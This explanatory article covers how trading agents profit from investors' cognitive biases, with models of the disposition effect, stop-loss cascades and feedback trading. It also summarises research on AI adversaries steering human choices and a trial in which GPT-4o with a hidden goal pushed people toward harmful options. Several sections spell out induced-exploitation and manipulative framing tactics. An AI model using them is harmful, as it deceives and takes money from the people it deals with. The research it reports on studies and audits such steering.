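# AI trading agents that exploit human cognitive biases: market manipulation, fairness and safer design

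## What does it mean for a trading agent to exploit a cognitive bias?

A trading agent is software that decides for itself what to buy and sell, and when. It may trade in the same markets as retail investors, who are private individuals trading with their own money. Many of these investors' mistakes reflect cognitive biases, which are systematic, predictable departures from the choices that would best serve a person's own aims. Predictable mistakes are easier to profit from than random ones because an agent can anticipate their direction. An agent exploits a bias when its profit depends on such a mistake and would shrink or vanish if the other trader chose well.

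The definition covers very different conduct, from buying what others sell too cheaply to artificially raising a price so that others buy in response. To tell these cases apart, readers need some knowledge of how exchanges handle orders, how trading software makes decisions and what researchers have measured about people's errors.

### Orders, prices and short sales

Most modern exchanges run on a limit order book, an electronic list of offers to buy and sell that have not yet been filled. A limit order sets the highest price at which a trader will buy, or the lowest at which they will sell, and stays in the book until someone accepts it. A market order trades at once against the best offers in the book. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's guide *Types of Orders*, a market order is guaranteed to trade but not at a particular price, while a limit order is guaranteed never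 to trade at a price worse than its limit. The spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer to sell in the book.

Price impact is the change in price that a trader's own orders cause. Suppose sellers offer 100 shares at $10.02 and another 200 at $10.05. A market order for 250 shares takes the first 100 at $10.02 and the other 150 at $10.05, for an average of about $10.04. The lowest remaining offer is now three cents higher. In a heavily traded share, such a move is trivial and soon disappears, but in a thinly traded one it can be large enough for other people to notice and react to.

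A market maker keeps limit orders on both sides of the book and earns the spread when others trade against them. In return, it supplies liquidity, letting people trade when they like without moving the price much, and it risks trading with someone better informed. A short seller profits from a fall in price by borrowing shares, selling them, and later buying the same number back for less to return to the lender. If the price has risen instead, the seller loses the difference.

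### Rules, rewards and language

A rule-based algorithm follows instructions that a programmer wrote, so anyone who reads the code can work out what it will do. Liu, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *Limited or Biased*, filled a simulated exchange with such programs. Their market maker posts equal quantities at preset distances from the middle of the spread. Their momentum agents buy when the short-run average price is higher than the long-run average.

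A reinforcement-learning agent starts without a strategy and learns by trial and error to repeat actions that earned reward. In the simulator of Liu and colleagues, the agent chooses once a minute whether to buy, sell or hold, using data about its cash, its holdings, recent prices and the state of the order book. Its reward is the change in the value of its portfolio. The reward is the same whether a given gain comes from a good forecast or from another trader's panic, so the agent can learn to profit from biases even if its designer never considered them.

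The owner of a language-model agent states a goal in ordinary words. The model receives prices and news as text and writes out a decision, which other software turns into an order. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (Ishbulatov, 2026) compares such agents with compact trained networks and concludes that the language-model agents are more flexible but less interpretable and reproducible. A rule-based program has only the knowledge of human error that its programmer put in, and a learning agent has to find the pattern itself, but a language model may have learned from decades of published research on investors before it places an order.

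### The biases

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. A framing effect occurs when someone chooses differently because the same options are described differently. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) reported both patterns in *Prospect theory*.

The disposition effect is the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. Barberis and Xiong (2009), in *What Drives the Disposition Effect?*, describe the standard measurement, which the economist Terrance Odean made using 10,000 households with accounts at an American discount broker. On days when they sold something, these investors sold 14.8 percent of their holdings that were at a gain and 9.8 percent of those at a loss. Superior information does not seem to explain the habit, since the winners they sold returned 3.4 percent more over the following year than the losers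 they kept. Taxes don't explain it either, because selling at a loss can reduce a tax bill and selling at a gain can increase it.

Trend chasing is buying because the price has risen and selling because it has fallen, and a person or program that does this is called a feedback trader. The momentum agents described above are feedback traders, so following a trend is not always an error. It becomes a bias when it works against the trader's own aims, as when someone who wants a good return keeps buying after the rise is over. After a price rise, trend chasing leads people to buy and the disposition effect leads them to sell, so an agent that counts on the wrong one will lose money.

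### The value function and a worked example

The usual mathematical account of the disposition effect starts from prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point instead of total wealth. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted the following function to the choices of 25 graduate students, who had compared gambles with sure amounts in three one-hour sessions:

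$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\[2pt] -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

Here x is the gain or loss. The exponent, 0.88, makes each additional dollar matter a little less than the one before. The loss weight, 2.25, makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain. Both figures are medians across the students.

Suppose an investor paid 100 for a share that now stands at 90 and is equally likely to go to 80 or 100. Selling locks in a loss of 10, which has a value of about −17.1. Holding gives an even chance of losing 20 or nothing, which has a value of about −15.7, half that of a certain loss of 20. Holding feels less bad, so the investor holds. If the share instead stands at 110 and is equally likely to go to 100 or 120, selling has a value of about 7.6 and holding about 7.0, so the investor sells.

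The choice doesn't change the average outcome in money in either case. The owner's mistake shows in the prices they would accept. By the same formula, the owner of the losing share would refuse anything below about 90.90 for a share worth 90 on average, and the owner of the winning share would accept anything above about 109.10 for one worth 110. Ordinary caution could explain accepting less than a share's average value, but not demanding more. The owners treat the two shares differently because of the purchase price, which has no bearing on where either share goes next.

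The loss weight plays no part in either decision. It multiplies both sides of the comparison at 90 and neither side at 110, so it cancels, and the exponent does all the work: any exponent below 1 produces the pattern. Later evidence mostly points to more curvature than the 1992 figure. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and arrived at averages equivalent to exponents of about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses. With those numbers the 90-cent discrepancies grow to between two and three dollars. The average hides a good deal, though. According to *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), 24 percent of the loss estimates in that collection have an exponent of 1 or more, and an owner of that kind has no preference for holding the loser. (The example also leaves out probability weighting,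 the part of prospect theory in which people distort the odds. The 1992 students gave an even chance less than half the full weight, which would strengthen both choices.)

The loss weight matters once the reference point moves. Suppose the owner of the share at 90 stops thinking about the 100 paid and measures gains and losses from today's price. Selling then has a value of zero. Holding is an even chance of gaining or losing 10, which has a value of about −4.7, so the owner sells. The share and the odds are the same, but changing the reference point has reversed the decision. This is a framing effect, and it requires a loss weight above 1.

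Researchers disagree about how far the weight on losses exceeds 1. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955 (95 percent interval 1.820 to 2.102). *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) cites two lower figures: 1.31, from a meta-analysis of 17 studies, and 1.07, from a reanalysis of Brown and colleagues' data in which Yechiam and a coauthor kept only gambles with gains and losses of equal size and no fixed order. Results also depend on who takes part. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2025), 28 percent of American undergraduates accepted an even chance of winning 10 dollars or losing 12, compared with 60 percent of a representative sample of the US population. The paper estimates that around half of Americans are loss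 tolerant, with a weight below 1, so an agent built on the textbook figure of 2.25 would misjudge many people. Loss-tolerant people are hardly safe from exploitation, though, since they hold more of their assets in shares, gamble more and report more financial shocks.

Software can also have a loss weight. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports values scattered around 1, from 0.88 to 1.585, for a range of models. The value is easy to change through the prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih measured 1.09 for ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, when they gave it no research to draw on, and 1.79 when they told it to answer from the abstract of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis. A language-model agent may therefore be the biased party in a trade.

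A more basic objection is that the value function does not necessarily produce the disposition effect. The worked example begins after the purchase, but an investor with a loss weight of 2.25 would never have bought a share that offered an even chance of gaining or losing 10. To buy at all, that investor needs a good expected return. Barberis and Xiong used the 1992 estimates to simulate 10,000 investors who cared about their profit at the end of the year. When the share had an expected return of 10 percent, the investors sold losers more readily than winners at every trading frequency tested, the reverse of what Odean found.

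Prospect theory can predict the opposite of the disposition effect, which is the tendency to sell winning shares and keep losing ones. In a two-period example, the share either rises 25 percent or falls 15 percent in each period, and the investor starts with 4.0 shares. After a rise, the investor has a gain of about 40 and is nearly indifferent to risk as long as some gain remains. The investor therefore increases the holding to 5.05 shares, which is small enough to preserve an overall gain if the price then falls. After a fall, the loss is only about 24, so the investor can sell down to 3.06 shares and still have a chance of breaking even. Prospect theory produces the disposition effect more reliably if people feel gains and losses when they sell rather than at the end of the year. The disposition effect is well documented, but this popular explanation for it holds only under some conditions.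 An agent therefore has better evidence for predicting sales from past sales than for deriving them from prospect theory.

### Passive, induced and interface exploitation

Most legal, fairness and design disputes about agents that profit from biases depend on the kind of exploitation involved, because the kinds differ in what causes the human error.

Passive exploitation is betting against an error that other traders have already made, without acting to cause it. For example, a company reports good results and its share price rises from 100 to 110. Recent buyers hurry to lock in their gains and sell at prices slightly below what the news justifies. The agent buys from these sellers, who would have sold even if the agent had not existed, and waits for the price to rise.

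Induced exploitation is trading or placing orders so that biased traders make an error from which the agent then profits. For example, an agent quickly buys a thinly traded share, causing a price rise of several percent that would not otherwise have happened. Feedback traders buy because the price has risen, and the agent sells to them near the top.

In interface exploitation, an agent shapes what a person sees or hears so that they trade to the advantage of the agent or its owner. Suppose a broker earns a fee on every trade and runs an assistant inside its app. When a customer's share has dropped from 100 to 90, the assistant can show either the loss since purchase or just today's price with the range of likely moves. By the arithmetic above, a loss-averse customer holds if shown the loss but sells if shown only the price and range, which earns the broker a fee.

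A trading agent can exploit a cognitive bias even if neither the agent nor anyone behind it knows about the bias. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, an investor with loss aversion and distorted probabilities made an average of 117 cents a day, while an unbiased investor in the same market made 1,060. The other programs in the simulations followed fixed rules and had no information about anyone's psychology, but they kept the money that the biased investor failed to earn.

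The kinds of exploitation also don't correspond exactly to legal categories. Market manipulation is conduct that the law forbids because it creates a false price or a false impression of supply, demand or value. Spoofing is a form of manipulation in which a trader places orders, intending to cancel them before they trade, to mislead others about supply or demand. A spoofer may exploit trend chasers, but fake orders can also fool a rational trader who assumes the order book is genuine, without exploiting any cognitive bias. Conversely, a large, genuine purchase can prompt many trend chasers to buy, and whether that is unlawful depends on legal tests of purpose and effect.

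The line between passive and induced exploitation is the hardest to draw, because every purchase affects the price to some degree. An agent that buys into a rising market is betting on the trend, but it also adds slightly to it. The distinction depends on how much of the agent's profit comes from other people's reactions to its own orders. In a simulator, a researcher can measure this by running the same day twice with the same random draws, once with the agent and once without. A regulator can't make this comparison for a real trading day, because there is no record of that day without the agent.

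## How does a predictable bias turn into someone else's profit?

Traders can profit from someone else's mistake only once it affects a price. If a biased owner sells a share worth 110 for 108, the buyer gains 2 only if the price later reaches 110. An agent therefore needs to predict the direction of the mistake and have some reason to expect the price to correct.

### Slow reactions to news

The disposition effect supplies both. Grinblatt and Han modelled a market shared by rational investors and investors with this bias. In *The Disposition Effect and Momentum* (Grinblatt and Han, 2002), the biased investors pull the market price away from the share's fundamental value, meaning the price it would have if nobody had the bias. A simplified version fits in one line:

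$$P = wF + (1-w)R$$

P is the market price, F is the fundamental value, and R is the average price the current owners paid. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when there are more biased investors or their bias is stronger.

Suppose w is 0.8, everyone paid 100 and the share is worth 100. Good news then raises its value to 110, but the price rises only to 108 because owners hurry to lock in their gains. The buyers have paid 108, so they have no gain to lock in. Once half the shares have changed hands, R is 104 and the price is 108.8. The price keeps climbing towards 110 without any further news, and this slow climb is the drift. If bad news instead cuts the value to 90, the price at first falls only to 92 because owners with losses refuse to sell, and a short seller can profit from the rest of the decline.

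The drift is proportional to the owners' unrealised gain, P minus R, which an agent can estimate from past prices and trading volume. Grinblatt and Han found that shares whose owners had large gains later earned more than shares whose owners had large losses. Once they accounted for these gains, momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, disappeared from their data.

Frazzini (2006), in *The Disposition Effect and Underreaction to News*, used mutual fund holdings to estimate what owners had paid for their shares. Prices drifted most after an announcement when good news reached owners with gains or bad news reached owners with losses. This is hard to explain by inattention alone, since people who are slow to read the news should be slow whatever they paid. A strategy built on the pattern earned more than 2 percent a month after adjustment for risk. Weisbrod, in a doctoral dissertation,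 found a stronger disposition effect among less sophisticated investors and in companies with less information available.

The mechanism depends on rational investors trading too little to close the gap. Every agent that buys at 108 pushes the price closer to 110, which leaves less profit for the next agent and gets the biased sellers a better price. The returns Frazzini measured also date from before the paper made the pattern public, so a trader today should probably expect less.

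### Stop-loss orders and price cascades

A stop-loss order to sell takes effect once the price falls to a chosen level, and a stop-loss order to buy takes effect once it rises to one. These orders can be a sensible way to limit a loss, but people place them at levels that make them exploitable.

*Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets* (Osler, 2002) examined 9,655 orders, worth more than $55 billion, from the Royal Bank of Scotland's currency business in 1999 and 2000. They included stop-loss orders and take-profit orders, which close a position after a favourable move. Almost 10 percent of the orders had a trigger price ending in 00, such as 123.00 yen to the dollar. Among the stop-loss orders to buy that the bank executed, 14.3 percent had trigger prices just above a round number, ending in 01 to 10, compared with 6.9 percent just below one, ending in 90 to 99. Stop-loss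 orders to sell clustered just below round numbers.

When the price falls through such a cluster of stop-loss orders, the triggered sales push it down further, possibly into the next cluster. Osler calls this a price cascade. According to a Deutsche Bank commentary quoted in the paper, one wave of stop-loss selling began on March 7, 2002, when the dollar fell below 130.50 yen, and another began when it fell below 130. After the rate fell below 129.80, it reached 129.40 within seconds.

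Osler tested for cascades more generally by comparing how minute-by minute exchange rates from 1996 to 1998 behaved at round numbers and at thousands of arbitrary levels. In the 15 minutes after crossing a round number, the rate between the dollar and the German mark moved 0.061 percent on average, against 0.054 percent after crossing an arbitrary level. The move was larger at round numbers in 51 of 58 ten-day periods. Osler also compared clusters of stop-loss orders with clusters of take-profit orders, which trade against the trend and so cannot feed a cascade. Prices responded more strongly and for longer to the stop-loss clusters, though mostly for hours and not days.

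An agent could exploit the pattern by selling short just above a round number, pushing the price through it and buying back from the people whose stop-loss orders have just gone off. Currency traders call this "running the stops". Osler reports the practice as market lore and did not measure it. The average effect is also tiny. An extra 0.007 percent is worth $70 on a million-dollar position, before the cost of the spread, so the money would have to come from the occasional large cascade. Statistics can't prove that the orders caused the moves either, as Osler acknowledges, although the paper examined central bank intervention and chaotic price dynamics and found both unlikely explanations. (The orders date from after the price data, so the argument also assumes that traders' habits had not changed.)

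Information matters more with stop-loss orders than with the drift. Only the customer and the dealing bank know where an individual order is, so the bank has an advantage over an outside agent, which can only guess that the order is near a round number. If everyone could see the orders and had unlimited capital, other traders would buy when triggered sales pushed the price down, and their buying would stop the decline. When traders can't see the orders, even rational ones may mistake triggered sales for selling by someone with bad news, and sell too.

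### Buying ahead of feedback traders

A stop-loss seller is a feedback trader with a preset trigger. Other feedback traders buy after a price rise, and there is good evidence that many people expect recent price changes to continue. Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2018) review surveys and laboratory experiments in which investors had this expectation, including during the internet bubble.

Economists used to presume that rational speculators calm a market by trading against such people. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*, showed that speculators may instead do better to buy early, start the trend themselves and let feedback traders carry it further. Arnold and Brunner (2012), in *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?*, restate the model, which has four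 dates:

- At date 0, the price equals the asset's expected value, v.
- At date 1, speculators learn news that changes the expected value by Φ. Passive investors, who trade only on the gap between price and value, have not heard it yet.
- At date 2, passive investors learn the news, and feedback traders respond to the price change between dates 0 and 1. They buy β units for each 1 that the price has risen.
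- At date 3, the asset pays out its expected value plus or minus a random shock that nobody could foresee.

Speculators and passive investors dislike risk. At date 2 they will together sell α units short for each 1 that the price stands above expected value. If α is greater than β, the price at dates 1 and 2 is

$$p_1=p_2=v+\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\,\Phi$$

Suppose v is 100, Φ is 10, α is 30 and β is 10. The asset is now worth 110 on average. If speculators bid the price up to 110 at date 1, feedback traders will want 100 units at date 2, and the others will sell that many only at about 113.33. Speculators foresee this, so they bid the date 1 price up to 113.33, which makes feedback traders want even more. The price settles at 115, where feedback traders buy 150 units and lose an average of 5 on each, or 750 in total. Without speculators, the price would have stayed at 100 at date 1 and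 risen to 110 at date 2. Feedback traders would have seen the rise too late to react, and would have lost nothing.

This is induced exploitation, even though the speculators' news and orders are genuine. But the speculators don't make money by buying at date 1 and selling at date 2, because competition among them has already raised the price to 115. An agent profits from this trade only if it can buy before its rivals have bid the price all the way up. The expected 750 goes to whoever sells short at date 2, as payment for bearing the risk of the unforeseeable shock.

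The result also depends on timing. Arnold and Brunner added one more trading date before the payout and let feedback traders respond only to the latest price change. With the same numbers, the price now goes straight to 110 and stays there. Speculators can sell to the feedback traders at date 2 and buy back at date 3, before the shock, so they bear no risk and need no premium. Feedback traders buy and sell at 110 and lose nothing. Without speculators, the slow reaction of passive investors starts a trend and feedback traders end up buying 100 units at 113.33, so speculators protect feedback traders in this model rather than harming them as they did in the original.

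Real shares have no last trading date, which favours the calmer version. The original seems to better describe the days before an event that will settle a company's value, such as a court ruling, when traders have little time left to close a position.

### A worked example with price impact

Each speculator in the model is too small to move the price, but a single agent in a thinly traded share can move it and profit even without news. Suppose each share bought raises the price by 0.01, each share sold lowers it by 0.01, and the true value stays at 100.

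| Step | Shares | Average price | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent buys | 100 | 100.50 | 101.00 |
| Feedback traders buy | 150 | 101.75 | 102.50 |
| Agent sells | 100 | 102.00 | 101.50 |

The agent pays 10,050, receives 10,200 and gains 150. When the price returns to 100, the feedback traders have lost 1.75 on each of 150 shares, or 262.50. The other 112.50 goes to the remaining traders, who sold to the agent and the feedback traders above true value and then bought 100 shares back from the agent at a higher average price. Without feedback traders, the agent would buy at an average of 100.50, push the price back down as it sold, and receive the same average, so it would earn nothing.

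The agent's gain equals the price impact per share, times the number of shares it buys, times the number that feedback traders buy: 0.01 × 100 × 150 = 150. If feedback traders buy in proportion to the price rise, doubling the agent's purchase also doubles theirs, and the gain quadruples to 600. Halving the price impact halves their purchase too, which cuts the gain to a quarter. The strategy therefore works best in small, thinly traded shares, where each purchase moves the price more, and a reinforcement-learning agent could learn it there without being given the formula.

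The strategy can also fail. If the feedback traders don't appear and the price returns to 100 before the agent sells, the agent sells at an average of only 99.50 and loses 100. With that gain and loss, the strategy has to work more than 40 percent of the time to make money on average. Even when it works, a spread of 1.50 would wipe out the gain. A rival that noticed the pattern could also sell to the feedback traders first.

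### Profits without limit

An agent on an exchange can earn only as much as other people are willing to trade, but a firm that designs its own gambles has no such limit in theory. *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences* (Azevedo and Gottlieb, 2012) models a firm that cares only about its average profit and consumers who choose as prospect theory describes. Under conditions that virtually all published versions of the theory satisfy, the firm can make its expected profit as large as it likes.

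The trick relies on small probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman found that people tend to seek risk when a gain is unlikely, as buyers of lottery tickets do. Suppose someone treats a 1 percent chance as if it were 5 percent, but otherwise counts money at face value. This person will pay up to 100 for a 1 percent chance of 2,000. The chance is worth 20, so the firm expects to keep 80. Nothing in the buyer's preferences limits the stakes, so if every amount is a thousand times larger, the buyer will pay 100,000 for a 1 percent chance of 2 million, and the firm expects to keep 80,000.

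Azevedo and Gottlieb also showed that for any gamble on offer, there is another that both the firm and the consumer would prefer, so the standard models of monopoly and competition have no equilibrium. This is a reason to treat the result as a warning about the theory as much as about firms. Liu, Miller and Psomas, in *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, call the conclusions absurd and ask what happens when the seller has less freedom. In one setting, the buyer's payment may be random but the seller can never pay the buyer, which rules out the giant prize. In this setting and two others, selling the goods at fixed prices, either separately or as a bundle, earns a good share of the maximum revenue possible under any permitted scheme.

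Most of Azevedo and Gottlieb's assumptions fail on a stock exchange. People have limited wealth, and someone who overvalues a 100 ticket may well refuse to stake 100,000. A trading agent also can't design a separate gamble for each counterparty, because it trades existing securities at prices open to everyone. The result applies more closely to a firm that creates products for retail investors, or an app that chooses which long shots to show them. Options that pay out only after an extreme price move are already much like the lottery ticket.

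### When competition protects people

Open prices can protect even people with very strange preferences. Laibson's lecture slides *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018) give the example of someone who believes that eating an apple will save their life. They would pay $10 million for one, but competing sellers charge everyone the same price, so the mistake costs them nothing. If they believe that only one farm's apples will work, that farmer can charge them nearly everything they have.

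A more worrying possibility is a Dutch book, a series of trades that each look attractive at the time but together leave a person with strictly less than they started with. Laibson's example is a consumer who can consume 3 units today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. This person always gives the present twice the weight of any later day and wrongly expects to be more patient tomorrow. A monopolist first offers to swap the plan for 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46, which seems just as good to the consumer. The next day, the consumer is impatient again and swaps the remaining 1.46 and 1.46 for 1.84 and 0.92. The consumer ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, which is less than the original plan on every day, and the monopolist keeps about 0.33 of the 6 units.

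If traders compete for the same customer, the first swap gives the customer 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and the second returns them to 3, 2 and 1. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves that, in general, nobody in a competitive market takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what they have. The theorem covers any preferences that can be added up separately for each period, and any beliefs about one's own future behaviour, however wrong.

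This protection doesn't extend to the feedback traders in the worked example. The theorem assumes that everyone takes prices as given, whereas the agent moves the price on purpose. It also concerns people who misjudge how patient they will be, while the feedback traders misjudge where the price is going. Trading costs weaken the protection further. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that these costs make Dutch books plausible, but only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour. Any investor who overestimates their own self-control and pays a spread on each trade meets both conditions.

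Competition also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If Laibson's consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days, trading at competitive prices again leads to 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, so nobody has taken anything from the consumer, but on each day the consumer would have preferred the original plan.

Competing firms may also have no reason to correct their customers' mistakes. Suppose an account costs a bank 100 to provide, and half the customers fail to foresee 60 in extra fees. Competition drives the upfront price down to 70. Customers who don't foresee the fees pay 130 in total, while the others pay 70 and spend effort worth, say, 10 to avoid them. A rival that exposes the fees and charges 100 with no extras gains nothing, because customers who learn about the fees do better by staying with their bank and avoiding them. Laibson calls this the curse of education. Competition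 may likewise fail to stop a broker from profiting from the errors its app's customers make.

### Do irrational traders disappear?

The economists Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama argued that irrational traders buy high and sell low, so they lose money to rational ones until they no longer affect prices. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, replied with a model in which noise traders, who trade on mistaken beliefs, can earn higher expected returns than rational investors.

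They start from the danger of betting against unpredictable traders. Suppose an agent knows a share is worth 100 and sells it short at 110. If the noise traders grow more enthusiastic and push the price to 125, the agent is down 15 a share, and it may have to buy back at that price if it runs out of money or the lender recalls the shares. Rational traders therefore bet cautiously, and the price can stay wrong. The noise traders' moods create a risk that the market has to reward people for bearing. Noise traders who are too optimistic hold more of the risky asset than others do, so they collect more of the reward.

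This reply has limits. Arnold and Brunner point out that if the price has a floor, as share prices do at zero, the model contains an arbitrage opportunity, a sure profit that rational traders would take. An agent with limited capital and impatient lenders still faces the risk in practice, but because of those constraints rather than the reason in the model. A higher expected return also doesn't guarantee survival. An investor who borrows heavily to buy shares may have the highest average return of anyone because of a few very large gains, and still go broke most of the time.

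The reply also applies only to noise traders who are paid for holding risk. The feedback traders in the worked example pay 15,262.50 for shares worth 15,000, so they lose 1.7 percent in a single round and get nothing in return. At that rate, about forty rounds would halve their money. An agent that profits from such traders would need a steady supply of them. In real markets, new investors who have never been through a crash keep arriving, and investors who have lost money often top up their accounts from their wages.

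## Can a machine learn a person's biases and steer their choices?

The strategies described so far start from a bias economists have already identified. An agent could instead start from records of people's choices and find weaknesses itself, including ones nobody has named. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, presents software of this kind and three experiments on volunteers.

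### Practising on a simulated person

Reinforcement learning takes hundreds of thousands of training steps, far too many for human volunteers, so the researchers first built a simulated person. They trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past events from one step to the next, on records of people doing an ordinary version of a task. It learned to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. The researchers then froze this network and trained a second program, the adversary, against it. The adversary received a reward whenever the simulated person did what the researchers wanted. Finally, new people did the task with the adversary in control, while the first network tracked their choices and passed its summary to the adversary.

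In the first experiment, people chose repeatedly between two squares on a screen. They saw a smiling face when they earned a cent and a sad face when they earned nothing. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it could not just make the target square pay better. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) provided the task and the records of 484 earlier players. When the adversary was then tested on 157 new people, they chose the target square 70 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 50 percent. The simulated person had chosen it 76.4 percent of the time.

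The adversary did this mostly by placing the other square's rewards on turns when the person was very likely to choose the target and so miss them. It rewarded the target several times in a row at the start, then less often once the habit had formed, saving some rewards to win the person back after a lapse. Some simulated players would try the other square once, get nothing and return to the target, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

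These people were not necessarily worse off. Someone who flipped a coin would collect about 25 of the 50 rewards, about as many as someone who found every reward on the target and missed all the others. The experiment therefore measures control over choices, not how much money a controller could take.

The adversary's tactics were specific to people. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it steered the algorithm to the target 73.4 percent of the time. When they swapped the opponents in simulation, the adversary trained on human data steered Q-learning to the target only 55.2 percent of the time, and the one trained against Q-learning steered the simulated humans there 58.1 percent of the time. An agent that learns to exploit artificial feedback traders in a simulator may likewise do much worse against real ones.

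People can also design equally effective steering by hand. Dan and Loewenstein used the same task for a competition between psychological principles and mathematical models of choice. *Behind RaCaS*, the winning team's account, reports that the entries were tested on 3,521 people and that the winner was a hand-written rule that drew 69.8 percent of choices to the target. The team had noticed that volunteers enjoyed feeling they had worked out the pattern, so their rule rewarded choices of the target at regular, slowly lengthening intervals and made the pattern less predictable when someone strayed from the target. The team's best schedule fixed in advance reached about 64 percent, so most of the effect didn't depend on watching the individual. The adversary's advantage is that it needed no such insight into why people choose what they do.

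### Mistakes and trust

The second experiment gave the adversary much less to work with. People saw 350 symbols in quick succession and had to press a key for the common kind, which made up 90 percent, and hold back for the rare kind. The adversary could only choose when the rare symbols appeared, and it received no information about how the person was doing. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. It had spread the rare symbols through the task but put more of them near the end, when people slip more often. (The researchers left out anyone with 32 or more errors, so the result doesn't cover the least attentive.)

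The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee. The adversary had trained on a network fitted to data from 232 people whose trustee had repaid at random.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible as the trustee in a trust game. It repaid investors generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it sometimes returned 75 percent to encourage larger investments. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that made random repayments.

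The researchers trained another adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. If a person sent 10 units, these became 30, and returning 10 of them left both sides with 20. In games with 155 people, the gap in earnings was smaller than with either the random trustee or the profit-seeking one. This adversary also encouraged people to invest more, because it could not equalize earnings when they sent very little. Both adversaries had practised on the same simulated investor, so the difference in how they treated people came from the reward their designers chose.

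### Finding traces of steering

Someone winning or losing cents on a screen has little chance of noticing a pattern like this, since each reward looks like luck. In *Attractor Inversion*, a reanalysis presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, George, Iyer and colleagues looked for traces of the adversary in the choices. They studied the two-square and symbol tasks with a four-unit network, small enough to analyse mathematically, and calculated its fixed points, the levels of preference at which it settles if the same thing keeps happening.

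For a square that repeatedly gives no reward, the fixed point was normally −0.24 on a log-odds scale, or about a 44 percent chance of choosing that square again. Under the adversary it was 1.11, or about 75 percent. This fits the tactic of making rewards less frequent so that people learn to stay with an option that isn't rewarding them. In the symbol task, the fixed point for the rare symbol went from −2.81 to 1.32. That change seems much larger than about two extra errors per person, perhaps because a fixed point describes endless repetition, which nobody in the experiment went through.

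In the proposed audit, an auditor fits the small network to each user's record of choices and rewards, calculates the fixed point for an unrewarded choice, and flags users whose fixed point has drifted outside the normal range. That range is hard to set because honest rewards also change habits. During a long rising market, for example, people can learn to keep buying after a bad week without anyone steering them.

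George and colleagues also report that a person's fixed point before the steering predicted their susceptibility to it, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36 percent who resisted had been nearly indifferent at the start. Part of such a correlation can be an artefact. If susceptibility is the change from a noisy first measurement, people with extreme first values will seem to move more. If the prediction holds up, both auditors trying to protect the most susceptible users and unscrupulous firms trying to exploit them could use it to find them.

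### Steering by conversation

A language-model agent can influence people without controlling any rewards. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial in which 233 people talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of eleven psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency. All three versions had the person's personality test results.

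In the financial half of the trial, 116 participants compared four unbranded options for each of three shopping decisions: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. One option suited the stated needs and budget. The others were a probable scam, an expensive product with unnecessary features, and a subscription that started cheap but ended up over budget. In the emotional half, 117 people chose how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work. Everyone rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns, and the researchers treated the highest-rated option as the person's choice.

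| Agent | Financial: moved to a harmful option | Financial: moved to the best option | Emotional: moved to a harmful option | Emotional: moved to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its abstract gives slightly higher financial figures for the first two agents, 35.8 and 62.3 percent.)

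For harmful moves, the gaps between the neutral agent and the other two had effect sizes of 0.64 to 0.68 (Cohen's h), where 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. The list of tactics made no significant difference to people's choices. In the financial half, 13.2 percent of people who met the agent with a hidden goal and 28.9 percent of those who met the one with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Large majorities of both groups still called their agent helpful.

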